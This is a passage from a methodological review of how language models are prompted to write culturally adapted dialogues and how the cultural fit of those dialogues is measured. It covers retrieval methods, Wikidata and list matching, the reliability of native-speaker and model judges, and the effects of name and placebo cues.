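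The evidence that the statements improve whole dialogues is weak. Raters compared 100 pairs of dialogues that GPT-3.5 wrote with and without the statements. On cultural sensitivity, they preferred the version with statements in 28.3% of judgements and the version without in 22.7%, and called the other 49% ties. With three raters per pair, that is 85 votes against 68, and a split at least this uneven would arise by chance about one time in five. The benefit was clearer when the models wrote only the next line of a conversation, where the statements significantly improved cultural sensitivity for all three models tested (GPT-3.5, a Mistral model and Google's Bard).

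Raters may also reward detail that is wrong. In another story, Ali from Tunisia is deciding how to spend his birthday in Tokyo. The program added a statement that people in Japan celebrate birthdays with symbolic rituals and traditional ceremonies. GPT-3.5 then had Ali's friend Hiroshi suggest praying at a shrine and drawing a paper fortune, as Japanese birthday traditions. Visitors to shrines draw these fortunes all year, especially at New Year, and drawing one isn't a usual part of an adult's birthday. All three raters preferred this reply overall, and two found it more culturally sensitive. Only 41% of the raters for this task described themselves as very familiar with the cultures.

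The search can also miss the relevant norm. When Carlos from Argentina greets Jihoon in Korea with a pat on the back, the two closest statements are about beckoning politely and about patting someone to encourage them. Neither covers how Koreans greet a new acquaintance.

Stories about visitors suit this method because the host has a reason to explain the custom aloud. Two friends from Tokyo would pay the bill without discussing tipping, so a statement about tipping gives the model less to write about in their conversation, and a rater would have less to notice.

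### Web search or a curated collection

*Towards Geo-Culturally Grounded LLM Generations* (Lertvittayakumjorn, Kinney and colleagues, 2025) compared Google search with a fixed knowledge base of about 468,000 text entries assembled from four datasets. Roughly half the entries are summaries of Wikipedia articles. More than 40% just name a dish, a landmark or a type of art and its country, so much of the knowledge base is effectively a list of entities. Only 5% come from the dataset that describes what people do in particular situations.

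On multiple-choice questions, search gave Gemini 1.5 Flash its best results. Search raised its accuracy on everyday facts about Ethiopia from 60.3% to 74.2%, while the best version using the collection reached 62.9%. Search also helped most when Gemini had to judge whether a character's behaviour was acceptable in a given country. The collection often returned text about the right country but the wrong situation, or the reverse.

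But search also led to more stereotyped answers. Each question in the stereotype test describes someone in a word or two, such as "a fighter", and offers four nationalities. The only correct response is that the model is unsure. Gemini picked the stereotypical nationality considerably more often with search than without it.

The collection had a milder effect on Gemini. Across the three models in the study, one way of using it reduced stereotyped answers, even though 6,871 of its entries are stereotypes. Each of those entries begins with "One stereotype of". This label, which web pages seldom provide, may make a model less likely to treat the rest of the entry as fact.

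Neither source improved open-ended writing. Gemini wrote stories set in ten countries, from prompts such as one asking for a story in which someone arrives at a dinner party at a socially acceptable time. Ninety raters, nine from each country, scored how culturally informed the stories were, without knowing which method had produced them. The scores did not differ significantly between methods, though the study was large enough to detect a fairly modest difference.

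With search, Gemini sometimes summarised the topic instead of telling a story, and raters marked it down. Both sources did make some stories more specific. Gemini's unaided story about a shared meal in Mexico was generic, but with the sources it named many particular dishes and games. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues conclude that knowing facts about a culture differs from writing like someone who has lived in it. The second ability matters more for writing a conversation.

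### A script of dialogue acts

Vasselli and colleagues replace translation with a script that labels each English line as one of 15 acts, such as informing, offering, agreeing or rejecting. The boast about margaritas becomes an "inform" act whose subject is the restaurant and whose object is the drink. The script contains no facts about the culture. The model also writes short biographies of the speakers, with their ages and relationship, to keep the tone and formality consistent.

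GPT-4o did better with this method than with a single prompt that asked it to translate and localise at once. Raters judged which conversation in each pair had a tone or style that better suited the situation. They preferred the scripted version to the single-prompt version by 75.0% to 7.5% in Italian, 67.5% to 20.0% in German and 67.5% to 23.8% in Chinese. The single-prompt conversations often kept American details, including the margaritas, and some of their lines sounded like a textbook or were too formal or too casual.

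Tone is part of manners, so this result is more relevant to norms than a preference for a local drink would be. But it comes from only two raters per language, who did not judge whether the speakers followed any particular norm. The biographies may explain some of the improvement, since they give the model the speakers' ages and relationship, which it can use to set the level of formality.

A developer could also edit the acts, which Vasselli and colleagues leave unchanged. Where manners require people to refuse an offer at first, the sequence "offer, agree" would become "offer, reject, offer, agree". The developer would then have supplied the norm, though the model would still have to word the refusal naturally.

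### Which inputs state the norm?

| Input | What the prompt contains about behaviour | Does it state the norm? |
|---|---|---|
| Written norms (Li and colleagues) | The rule and a situation that fits it | Yes |
| Worked examples (Hong and colleagues) | The rule and similar situations, corrected by hand | Yes |
| Retrieved statements (Nguyen and colleagues) | The statements closest to the story | Only if the search finds the right one |
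| Search or a collection (Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues) | Whatever text matches the request | Only if the text contains it |
| Dialogue act script (Vasselli and colleagues) | The acts of the English original and the speakers' relationship | No |

When the prompt states the norm, a conversation that follows it demonstrates instruction following, not norm transfer. That may be all a developer needs.

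To find out what a scene contributes, a researcher would have to give the model the relationship and the place without the norm. The fuller situations from NormDial would be risky to use for this, because ChatGPT wrote them to fit the norm and they may reveal it.

Worked examples need similar care even if the prompt states no rule. If every example shows a guest refusing food once, a refusal in the new conversation may be copied from them. A fairer test would use examples of one norm and score the conversation on another.

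A model can also learn unstated norms from feedback. In an experiment in *Cultural Adaptation within Repeated Social Interactions* (Liu, Reichart and Korhonen, 2026), a model tries to obtain something from a character who has a cultural background and unspoken expectations. After each meeting, the model receives a score of −1, 0 or 1 for its manners and writes down the norms it has inferred, such as presenting business cards with both hands. These notes go into the prompt for later meetings.

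All six models in the experiment scored higher with the notes, and Gemma 4 E4B's average rose from 0.13 to 0.34. The smaller Gemma model inferred norms about as close to the real ones as the larger model did, but it averaged only 0.16 with its notes. It was apparently worse at applying the norms it had inferred. The two Qwen models also inferred norms about equally well, but the smaller one scored slightly higher. All six are small models, and the strongest current models may apply their notes more reliably.

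From the second meeting on, the model is following a norm written in its own notes. The researchers also tried 15 scenarios with invented norms, such as paying respect to children in all situations, and hid the character's culture. The larger Gemma model averaged −0.42 without notes and −0.03 with them. The model could not have known these norms from a real culture, so the improvement must have come from the meetings and the scores. A template filled with Chilean names and dishes provides no such feedback, so any norm in the conversation has to come from what the model already associates with Chile.

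## How is a conversation judged culturally right, and can a model be the judge?

Researchers judge the cultural fit of generated text in three main ways. A program can check the text's names, foods and festivals against a list of local ones. Native speakers can read the text and score it. A model can score it faster and for less money. The three methods often disagree. They mostly measure local references, and either mix norms in with those references or leave norms out.

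### Matching against a list

Sahoo, Brahma and Desarkar (2025), in *DIWALI*, compiled 8,817 items specific to Indian culture, from all 36 states and union territories. The list covers 17 categories, including food, festivals, dances, clothing and personal names. The researchers asked seven small open models to adapt American texts for Indian readers, then scored the replacements:

adaptation score = (1/*N*) × Σ *I*(*w*)

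Here *N* is the number of replacements the model made, and *I*(*w*) is 1 if the replacement *w* matches an item on the list and 0 if it doesn't. An exact match ignores only details such as capitals and punctuation, while a fuzzy match also accepts similar wording. In the paper's example, a model replaces muffins with paratha (a flatbread), Christmas with Diwali and beer with ginseng. Paratha and Diwali are on the list but ginseng isn't, so the score is 2/3.

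Because *N* counts only the changes the model made, a model that renames one character Ramesh and leaves everything else American can score a perfect 1. The model also has to list its own replacements, and the score appears to be based on that list. Since the prompt includes "Ramesh" and "parathas" as examples, a weak model could score well by copying them.

Llama-3.2-1B, the weakest model in the study, had the highest exact-match score of the seven models on English maths problems for schoolchildren, 0.933. (An appendix gives 0.81 for what seems to be the same score, which is still the highest.) But when five Indian raters read 50 adapted problems from each model, they gave Llama-3.2-1B the lowest average for cultural relevance, 0.75 out of 5. They rated Llama-3.1-8B highest, with an average of 2.68, and its exact-match score was 0.605. Gemma-2-9B had the second-highest average rating and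 the lowest exact-match score.

Across the seven models, the rank correlation between the match score and the raters' judgments is −0.64, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. Seven models are too few to show that more matches go with worse adaptations, but nothing here suggests that a developer could replace the raters with the match score.

The score also depends heavily on the list. The same Llama-3.2-1B output scored 0.933 against DIWALI, 0.058 against an older collection called CANDLE, and 0.006 against DOSA, a set of 615 Indian items. Some of this difference is an improvement, because a longer list includes more real Indian items. But lists also contain mistakes. Before Sahoo and colleagues cleaned it, CANDLE listed the kimono as Indian clothing, "Light" as an Indian ritual and ginseng as an Indian drink. The ginseng entry would have made the one wrong answer in the paper's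 own example count as right.

A perfect list would still not help with manners. The Santiago barbecue gets the same score whether or not Camila apologises for being late.

### Matching against Wikidata

*MAKIEVAL* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) replaces the fixed list with Wikidata, the database that Stepanyan and colleagues also used. The study had seven models write short texts in 13 languages on everyday subjects, such as a person from China having dinner or a person from the United States reading a favourite book. It collected 500 texts for each combination of language, subject and country.

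GPT-4o mini picks out the dishes, books or garments in each text, and a program looks each one up in Wikidata. Many names are ambiguous ("Lemon" can be a fruit or a film), so the program follows each entry's links to broader categories until it reaches a suitable one, such as food. Each Wikidata entry has the same identifier in every language, so the program can recognise Peking duck in English and Chinese without translating either text.

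Zhao and colleagues calculate four measures from the matched entities:

- Granularity is the share that are specific, such as a book title instead of "a science fiction novel".
- Diversity is the number of different entities.
- Culture specificity is the share that Wikidata links to the country in the prompt.
- Culture consensus is the overlap between two languages, |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|, where *A* and *B* are the sets of entities in each.

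In the paper's illustration, three English texts about American readers mention *To Kill a Mockingbird* twice and *The Great Gatsby* once, so their diversity is 2 and their specificity is 1. Three German texts mention *To Kill a Mockingbird*, *The Old Man and the Sea* and *The Hobbit*. Their diversity is 3, but their specificity is about 0.66 because *The Hobbit* is British. Many Americans love *The Hobbit*, so the lower specificity doesn't make the German texts less true to American life.

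Diversity is the most useful criterion to add for anyone producing conversations in bulk. In one set, 499 of 500 English texts about American readers mentioned *To Kill a Mockingbird*. Each text would pass a list check on its own, so the repetition can only be found by counting across the whole set.

In samples in four languages that native speakers checked, GPT-4o mini extracted at least 97% of the entities, though it sometimes labelled utensils as food. Matching the entities to Wikidata was harder, and 26% to 36% of them had no entry, depending on the subject. The researchers looked through these and found many inventions, including books, songs and dishes that don't exist. Others may be real things that Wikidata lacks. The four measures use only matched entities, so the scores include no penalty for an invented dish or credit for a real village dish without an entry.

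Zhao and colleagues state that their method covers concrete things and is not designed to assess values or moral reasoning. It can't assess norms of conversation either, because Wikidata has entries for things like Peking duck but doesn't record norms such as who at the table should be served first.

### Ratings by native speakers

People can notice an odd apology as well as an odd dish, but their scores depend on what they are told to reward. The Indian raters used a scale on which 0 meant no adaptation, 2 meant that only proper nouns had changed, and 5 meant references so well integrated that no further adaptation was possible. Yet the sample problems for scores of 2 and 5 both change only the names. In the first, Gretchen, who has 110 coins, becomes Ramesh. In the second, Harry and James, who are comparing hours of sleep, become Rohan and Vijay. The second presumably earns a 5 because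 nothing else in it needed changing, so raters had to decide how much adaptation each problem needed before they could score it.

They often decided differently. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

where *p*ₒ is the observed share of agreement and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance. A value of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. For the seven models, kappa ran from 0.21 to 0.59. The rater from Mumbai gave Llama-3.2-1B an average of 1.26, while those from Hooghly in West Bengal and from Delhi both gave it 0.46. Even so, all five put that model last or joint last, so its poor result doesn't hang on one strict reader.

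Two model judges scored the adaptations from all seven models higher than the raters did. Llama-3.1-8B gave Llama-3.2-1B's adaptations 2.71 out of 5, and Mistral-7B gave them 3.21. The raters' averages for the seven models spanned almost two points, but Mistral-7B's ranged only from 3.17 to 3.35, so its scores barely separated the best model from the worst. Sahoo and colleagues suspect the judges give too much credit for swapped names. Both judges are small models from 2024 or earlier, and a current one would probably do better.

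### Judging the SEADialogues conversations

Al Kautsar and colleagues had three native speakers per language rate whole dialogues in four of their eight languages. GPT-4.1 mini also rated them, using a procedure called G-Eval. The model receives the criteria and a list of steps, and the final score is the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gives each one. If it puts a 90% probability on 3 and 10% on 2, the dialogue gets 2.9.

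The ranges below cover the four models that wrote the dialogues. Cultural relevance is scored from 0 to 3, and the last column is the rank correlation between the judge's scores and the native speakers' scores.

| Language | Native speakers | Model judge | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesian | 1.95–2.30 | 2.95–3.00 | 0.18 |
| Minangkabau | 1.88–2.17 | 2.49–2.99 | 0.25 |
| Thai | 0.71–1.59 | 1.33–2.99 | 0.51 |
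| Javanese | 0.36–2.23 | 2.09–3.00 | 0.69 |

Across the eight languages, the judge's average score was at least 2.9 in 24 of the 32 model-language combinations. Its scores differ most from those of native speakers in Thai, where native speakers gave Gemini 1.5 Flash 1.59 and GPT-4o mini 1.42, and the judge gave both 2.99.

The correlations are higher in the two languages where one model failed badly. Native speakers gave Llama 3.1's Javanese conversations an average score of 0.36, and the judge also gave them its lowest Javanese score. Both also scored Aya's Thai conversations lowest. In Indonesian, every model was passable and the judge gave nearly everything a 3, so there was almost no variation to correlate. The judge can apparently identify a conversation that fails completely, but can't rank the reasonable ones. Two other model judges did worse on cultural relevance in all four languages.

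A separate problem is that the rubric combines references and norms in one score. A dialogue earns 3 if it accurately reflects "norms, knowledge, and references", and 0 if it has no cultural aspect. The judge's steps are narrower and don't mention how the speakers treat each other. The judge has to read the dialogue, look for cultural references, decide whether they are accurate and assign a score.

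A judge that follows those steps could give full marks to a Javanese conversation in which a junior teacher and the head discuss puppet theatre correctly, even if the teacher addresses the head as an equal. It could also give 0 to a conversation about a broken printer in which the speakers show perfect Javanese manners. The native speakers had the same rubric without the narrower steps, so norms may have influenced their scores, but we can't tell how much from a single number.

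Averages on this scale are also hard to interpret. A score of 0 means culture is absent and 1 means it is wrong or stereotyped, so a set of dialogues averaging 1.5 could be uniformly mediocre, or half excellent and half without local content. The Thai ratings for Gemini had a standard deviation of 1.15, which suggests the dialogues varied widely.

The judge's fluency scores are another reason to be cautious about its judgments of address and politeness. Native speakers gave Aya's Javanese 1.09 out of 3 for fluency, close to the minimum, while the judge gave it 3.00. In Minangkabau, GPT-4o mini got 1.46 from native speakers and 3.00 from the judge. A judge that can't recognise broken Javanese is unlikely to notice the wrong speech level. Newer models know these languages better, but a developer would need to check that before relying on one.

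### Agreement within one point

The strongest result for a model judge comes from *CultureConverse*, in which a simulated user from East or Southeast Asia asks an AI assistant for help. The judge, GPT-5 mini, scores qualities such as helpfulness, harmlessness and how typical the situation is of the user's community from 1 to 5. To check it, 42 annotators matched by region and language rated 1,250 dialogues, with three ratings for each. The judge came within one point of the human consensus in 90.1% of cases, while pairs of annotators came within one point of each other in 87.5%. Its scores were on average 0.126 points lower than people's, whereas the judges of the Indian and Southeast Asian texts inflated theirs.

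Counting scores within one point of each other as agreement is lenient on a five-point scale. A judge that gives a 4 counts as agreeing with a 3, a 4 or a 5, though a 3 could mean a mediocre answer and a 5 an excellent one. Two people picking numbers at random would agree by this standard 52% of the time, since 13 of the 25 possible pairs are equal or adjacent.

The criterion is even easier to meet when scores bunch together. Suppose, with invented figures, that the human consensus is 2 for 10% of dialogues, 3 for 25%, 4 for 50% and 5 for 15%. A judge that gave every dialogue a 4 without reading it would be within one point 90% of the time, with an average error of 0.60. GPT-5 mini's average error was 0.581. GPT-5 mini did read the dialogues and may well tell good ones from bad, but its average error and its rate of agreement within one point can't establish that alone. A rank correlation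 would, because a judge that gives every dialogue the same score can't rank them.

The bunching is plausible because GPT-5 mini also played the assistant in all 1,250 test dialogues and had access to the hidden criteria for a good answer. Dialogues written with that help probably contain few serious failures, so they are a weak test of how well the judge catches such failures.

The comparison with human annotators also needs an adjustment. Two annotators differed from each other by 0.727 points on average, while the judge differed from the consensus of three annotators by only 0.581. But a consensus is easier to match than one person's ratings because it smooths out individual quirks. If the consensus is the average of three ratings and everyone's errors are independent and equally large, a fourth annotator would differ from it by about √(2/3), or 0.82, times as much as two annotators differ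 from each other, which is 0.727 × 0.82 ≈ 0.59. So GPT-5 mini was about as close to the consensus as another annotator would be, which is a respectable result, and it is cheaper than hiring one. The paper treats the judge as adequate for comparing models overall, but not for settling what is culturally true.

Unlike the other methods, CultureConverse gives its judge a hidden list of taboos for each scenario and asks for a separate yes-or-no verdict on whether the assistant broke any of them. The judge therefore only has to recognise a breach and doesn't have to supply the norms itself. For a Singaporean cooking for a client from Kelantan in Malaysia, the list includes serving pork or alcohol to Malay Muslim guests and using the same chopping board for pork and halal meat.

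Of these measures, this verdict comes closest to scoring norms alone, though it also includes general safety rules, such as not recommending falsified halal certificates. It records only breaches, so an assistant that never mentions who should eat first passes as easily as one that explains it well. It applies to the assistant's advice, not to the behaviour of characters such as Camila and Matías. The 90.1% figure describes the five-point scores, so it doesn't measure how reliable the yes-or-no verdict is.

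### Which judgements models get right

A single agreement figure can hide large differences between kinds of judgement. In *UPDESH*, Chitale, Gumma and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o's ratings with those of native speakers on 2,000 generated texts in Assamese, Gujarati, Hindi, Malayalam and Punjabi. A quarter of the texts were multi-turn conversations. The model and the speakers used the same instructions and the same scale from 0 to 2.

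Agreement was strong on toxicity and other problematic content, but lower on whether the language sounded plausible and whether a long dialogue repeated itself. Plausibility is closer to manners than repetition is, because a line can sound wrong if its form of address is too stiff or too familiar.

The strong agreement on toxicity is also less impressive than it looks. Chitale and colleagues generated the texts from harmless topics and expected little or no toxic content, and only 27 of about 10,000 ratings of all kinds were zeros. If a person and a model each flagged 1% of texts at random, they would still agree on 98%, and their kappa would be 0. Tests for broken norms could have the same problem. If most conversations in a test follow the norm, a judge that never notices a breach will still agree with people most of the time.

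### Measuring norms alone

A measure of norms has to separate behaviour from cultural references. In the barbecue example, this can be done by combining two sets of entities with two ways of arriving late, which gives four conversations.

| Conversation (invented) | Match with Chilean entities | Chilean norm for social arrivals |
|---|---|---|
| Emily apologises twice; burgers in Denver | Low | Not followed |
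| Emily doesn't apologise; burgers in Denver | Low | Followed |
| Camila apologises twice; choripanes in Santiago | High | Not followed |
| Camila doesn't apologise; choripanes in Santiago | High | Followed |

A good judge of norms would change its verdict when the apology changes, but not when only the sausages change. The Denver versions, which aren't wrong for Denver, show whether the judge is responding to behaviour or to surface details. A developer can run this test on any judge, human or model, before using it.

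The judge also needs the norm in writing, including the setting and the relationship it applies to, as the taboo lists in CultureConverse partly provide. Asking whether a conversation is "culturally correct" leaves the judge to choose the norm, and two judges may choose different ones. The answer should be "followed", "broken" or "did not arise", because a guest who arrives at seven gives the Chilean norm no chance to appear. The score is then

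norm score = followed / (followed + broken)

with the number of conversations in which the norm did not arise given alongside it. Without that number, a model could get a high score from a handful of cases.

Several people from the community should label a sample that includes plenty of norm violations, and researchers should report where these raters disagree. A split between older and younger raters may mean that the norm is changing, and averaging their answers would hide the change. Researchers should also report the model judge's false alarms and misses separately. Today's models probably label violations much better than ChatGPT did for NORMDIAL, but a judge's errors can still obscure a small effect.

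Errors do the most damage when they depend on the entities. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 30% of conversations follow the Chilean norm whether the entities are neutral or Chilean, so there is no norm transfer. The judge recognises all of these, but it also wrongly passes some of the other 70%. It passes 10% of them when the entities are neutral, and 25% when choripanes and Santiago make the scene feel authentic. The measured rates are then

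0.30 + 0.70 × 0.10 = 0.37 with neutral entities

0.30 + 0.70 × 0.25 = 0.475 with Chilean entities

The measured norm transfer would be about 0.105, and all of it would come from the judge. To catch this, people need to label a sample from each condition so that researchers can compare the judge's error rates across conditions. Researchers can also replace local names and foods with neutral ones before the judge reads the conversation, as long as they keep titles and forms of address, which may be the norm under test.

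## Do local names and places alone change how a model responds?

Local names and places change a model's responses, but often in ways that have little to do with the culture they point to. The most direct evidence comes from CAPRI, a set of conversations that Miao and colleagues built in 2026 to compare what a model infers about a user's country with how it uses that information. They chose units of measurement as the main test because each country has a standard, so a program can mark the answers right or wrong. For example, a French user should get a temperature in Celsius and an American user in Fahrenheit.

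### How CAPRI varies the cues

CAPRI adds cultural cues by slot filling. For each of 172 pictures, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote three short chats between a user and a chatbot: small talk, a request for information and a customer-support exchange. Each chat has two slots for these cues and ends with a question about the picture. In one, a customer with a thermometer gives a name and phone number, then asks what temperature it shows. The customer is Antoine in the French version, Zhang Wei in the Chinese one and James in the American one, and the phone number follows the local format. Other chats use newspapers, postcodes, mains voltages or date formats.

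The researchers filled the slots for Brazil, China, France, India, Iran, Israel, Japan, South Korea, the UK and the US. They left the UK out of questions about distance and room size, where it mixes metric and imperial units. This gave 4,992 conversations, each with six levels of cue.

| Level | What the model receives | French version |
|---|---|---|
| No history | Only the final question | No cue |
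| Neutral | The whole chat, with neutral wording in the slots | No cue |
| One cue | The chat up to the first cue, then the question | Antoine |
| Two cues | The chat up to the second cue, then the question | Antoine and a French phone number |
| Two cues, full chat | The whole chat | Antoine and a French phone number |
| Stated country | The neutral chat plus a statement of origin | "I am from France" |

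In one CAPRI task, the model names the user's country. In the other, it answers the question about the picture with a number and a unit, and only the unit is scored. In this second task, the model is asked to suit its answer to the user's cultural background. It still has to work out the local unit, but the request makes CAPRI an easier test than a scenario template that only mentions local things.

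People who had lived in each country for at least five years did the unit task too. They chose the right unit in 91% of the conversations set in that country, and in 75% of the American ones mixed in as a check. These figures are inflated because the researchers first removed annotators who got most answers wrong. Some annotators also measured rooms in *jō* (Japan) or *pyeong* (South Korea), traditional units that none of the models used.

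### Recognising the country and using its units

Without a cue, the models almost never identified the country, and they chose the right unit in about 30–60% of cases. A single cue raised accuracy in naming the country to around 80%, but accuracy in choosing units rose much more slowly. With two cues, the models named the country almost perfectly but still often used the wrong unit. Stating the country narrowed this gap for every model except Llama 3.2, which apparently failed to connect the country with its units.

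The models did much better when prompted to infer the user's background before answering. For the stronger models, this largely closed the gap between the two tasks. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had only a small gap after one cue and almost no gap after two. The smaller Qwen and Gemma models still had a clear gap.

The models' written reasoning helps explain the difference. With this instruction, the largest Gemma 4 model explicitly used the inferred country to choose its answer in 93% of cases, compared with 37% for a mid-sized version and 3% for the smallest. A program counted these cases by searching for linking words such as "so" and "therefore", which means it missed some reasoning that made the connection without them.

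The average score for units can also mislead. Of the ten countries, only the US uses imperial units for everything. Based on the conversation counts in the dataset, a model that ignored every cue and always answered in metric units and US dollars would be right about 74% of the time. The scores for American users, and for prices outside the US, are better evidence of adaptation than the average.

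CAPRI supports only a limited conclusion about manners. Units are official conventions, unlike a rule about when to arrive at a barbecue. CAPRI's cues also describe a chatbot's user, while a scenario template's cues describe characters. The text is in English, and the models are small or designed for speed. Larger models did better, so today's strongest ones may connect the country and the unit without being told to. Still, a model that recognises Antoine as French but gives him a temperature in Fahrenheit could plausibly recognise Camila as Chilean but have her apologise for being late.

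### Words for time and quantity

Miao and colleagues also tested words whose meaning varies more freely. The model looked at a clock and chose between morning, noon, afternoon, evening and night, or looked at something like a basket of eggs and chose between few, some, half, most and almost all. There is no right answer, so the researchers measured how often the answers differed between countries:

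*D* = [2 / (*N*(*N* − 1))] × Σ Pr(*y*(*B*) ≠ *y*(*B′*))

Here *N* is the number of countries, *y*(*B*) is the answer for country *B*, and the sum covers every pair of countries. Ten countries make 45 pairs. If a model calls 6 p.m. "evening" for seven countries and "afternoon" for the other three, then 7 × 3 = 21 pairs differ and *D* is 21/45, or 0.47. If it gives all ten the same answer, *D* is 0.

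Divergence generally rose as the cues accumulated, and rose further when the model had to infer the user's background first. But a higher *D* only means that the model treats countries differently, which it could do while getting every country's usage wrong.

A second measure compares each country's answers with those from the neutral chat:

*D*(*B*) = Pr(*y*(*B*, with cue) ≠ *y*(neutral))

By this measure, most answers stayed the same. Two implicit cues changed 7.9% of Gemini's answers and 5.6% of the largest Qwen model's. Stating the country changed 8.6% and 2.6%, respectively. Some of the changes are hard to attribute to culture. For example, Gemini described a basket of eggs as "some", switched to "half" for a user called Lucas who mentioned samba, and went back to "some" when the user said "I am from Brazil".

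The changes also tended to go the same way for every country. On ten pictures of clocks, the first cue moved Gemini's answer from "evening" to "night" for nine of the ten countries, and the second moved the boundary between noon and afternoon for seven. An Iranian name and an American name had the same effect. Part of the first shift may not come from the cue, since the one-cue chat ends earlier than the neutral one. *D*(*B*) counts all such shifts as responses to a culture, so it should be read with *D*, which ignores any change that all the countries share.

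### Cultural defaults

The conversations without cues show what the models assume about an unknown user. When asked for the country, the models most often declined to guess. When they named one, it was usually the US, and the largest Qwen model did so 94% of the time. Yet their units were mostly metric and their prices were almost always in US dollars (always, in Gemini's case), a combination that fits Ecuador better than any of the ten countries in the study.

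A cultural default can therefore be a mixture of several countries' habits. The preference for the dollar may come from the training text. In a large collection of web text, Miao and colleagues found 113 million mentions of "USD", about twice as many as for all the other currencies in the study combined. But frequency doesn't explain everything, since the models preferred metric units even though imperial units make up about 70% of the mentions of speed in that text.

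The evidence that a model's default follows its developer's country is weak. Stating that the user was Chinese changed 1.5% of the largest Qwen model's answers about time and quantity, while stating that the user was American changed 3.8%. The lower figure for China may reflect Qwen's origin at the Chinese company Alibaba, but the difference is only two changed answers against five, out of 132 conversations each. Stating that the user was Israeli also changed two answers. Miao and colleagues treat the differences between countries as trends, not a firm ranking.

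Defaults also affect judgements of politeness. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, had 23 models rate the politeness of workplace emails, the intimacy of tweets and the offensiveness of Reddit comments. They compared each model's ratings with the full spread of ratings from different groups of people. When the prompt didn't describe a rater, the models' ratings best matched those of White, college-educated people, and matched those of men and women about equally well.

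The match score runs from 0 to 1. The average gap between the scores for White and Black raters was 0.089 for models before instruction tuning and 0.047 for models after it. Instruction tuning trains models to follow requests. On a five-point scale, a gap of 0.089 equals moving more than a third of the ratings by one step.

Describing the rater in the prompt did not reliably correct this. It moved the ratings closer to those of majority groups and further from those of minority groups, most strongly for offensiveness. A cue can therefore change a model's default responses without bringing them closer to those of the people the cue describes.

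### What a nationality changes in a story

Bhatt and Diaz's *Extrinsic Evaluation of Cultural Competence in Large Language Models* (2024) looked at longer answers, which give a model more freedom than choosing a unit or a rating. They asked six models to write children's stories on 35 topics and explain 345 others, such as elections and inertia, for readers of 193 nationalities. For each topic, only the nationality in the prompt changed. The models, which included GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 8B, are now old and mostly small.

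The texts differed more between nationalities than between repeated answers for the same nationality, so randomness in generation doesn't fully explain the differences. Many of the differences were in names and objects. In one example, an American boy called Tommy finds a shiny red apple while playing in a park with friends, while in the Indian version a boy called Raj is playing with friends near a mango tree. The words most typical of GPT-3.5's Indian stories included Raj, Priya, "peacock" and "temple". Those most typical of its Nigerian stories included Tunde and Lagos, but also Zuri and Simba, which are Swahili names from the other side of Africa.

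Bhatt and Diaz then tested whether countries with similar values got similar texts. For each country, they ranked the others twice, first by how much wording their texts shared with that country's texts, and then by how close their answers were to that country's in two international surveys of values. They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when the orders are the same, −1 when they are reversed and 0 when unrelated. The typical result was slightly above zero with one survey and slightly below zero with the other.

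This suggests that the wording doesn't follow the values, but it is weak evidence about how the characters behave, because the similarity measure counts shared sequences of words. If Raj and Tommy both obeyed their grandmothers, their stories could still score as very different because the names, trees and fruit differ.

### Why a placebo cue is needed

Bhatt and Diaz repeated the same prompt, which shows how much the output varies by chance but not how much it changes when a word other than a cultural cue is changed. Mukherjee and colleagues used irrelevant details to try to measure that second effect. These details serve as a placebo, so they should resemble the cultural cues in form.

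The experiment used nine kinds of cue, with 30 examples and five wordings for each kind. Combining these with 200 questions gave 270,000 runs per model. Different cues for the same country often had different effects, though their effects should have been similar if the model were responding to culture. On 50 science questions, where culture shouldn't matter, naming India changed 7 of Llama 3's answers and naming biryani changed 14. Llama 3 also judged it acceptable to pick a neighbour's prize roses when the imagined person was learning the programming language Groovy, but unacceptable when the person was learning Java.

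The published version of Mukherjee and colleagues' paper limits its warning to models that, unlike GPT-4, react strongly to arbitrary cues. Newer models can still react this way. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from 2025, on 919 medical questions. Changing the patient's gender changed 14.9% of its answers, and rewording one sentence without changing its meaning changed 14.1%. The difference is about seven questions and could easily be due to chance, so the 14.9% figure is not by itself evidence of gender bias.

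Yang and colleagues propose comparing the two kinds of edit on each prompt separately:

Δ = *d*(original, cultural edit) − *d*(original, harmless edit)

Their examples use gender and style instead of culture. The distance *d* is the change in the probabilities of the model's possible answers, and the test is whether Δ is above zero on average. Comparing probabilities detects shifts that counting changed answers would miss, such as a fall from 95% to 85% for "yes". The harmless edit should change about as many words as the cultural edit, since larger edits tend to cause larger changes in the probabilities.

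When Yang and colleagues applied this method to an earlier medical study of gender and writing style, only 5 of 120 tests remained significant. The method can still detect real effects, since it found a clear gender bias on a task where models guess people's occupations from short biographies.

The direction of a change matters as well as its size. Placebo cues can change as many answers as cultural cues but have no net effect if half the changes go each way. Norm transfer measures net movement towards the norm, so these changes don't inflate it. A shift in the same direction under all cues does inflate it. In Gemini's clock results, for example, nearly every country's cues moved the answer towards "night". A placebo such as a house number might not reveal this problem if the model is reacting to any foreign name.

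The barbecue experiment could therefore include a second foreign culture with a stricter punctuality norm, such as Sudan's. If the model responds to the specific culture, Chilean names should make the host more relaxed about a guest who is twenty minutes late, but Sudanese names should not. If both sets of names make the host equally relaxed, the Chilean result isn't norm transfer, even though the effect is larger than that of changing the house number.

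### Stated, implied and language cues

The way a model is given the same information can also change the results. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models with six kinds of cue: a name or a stated group, each placed either in the user's message or in the background instructions, and chat histories from either real people or a model. The groups were defined by gender, race or age. The models gave about 10.5 million responses to 1,666 requests for advice, judgements and writing.

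Average answers were similar across the cues, but the differences between groups depended on which cue was used. For one health question, Gemma 3 answered "no" to a user with a female name and "yes" to one with a male name. When the prompt stated the user's gender instead, men and women both got "no", and with chat histories both got "yes". A researcher who used only names would therefore find a gender difference on this question that doesn't appear with either of the other cues.

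Stated groups generally produced larger differences than names or histories. According to Weeber and colleagues, a parallel study by Tonneau and colleagues found the strongest effects for dialect and stated groups. Dialect is therefore worth testing separately in generated conversations, since a template can keep names and places fixed while changing how one speaker talks.

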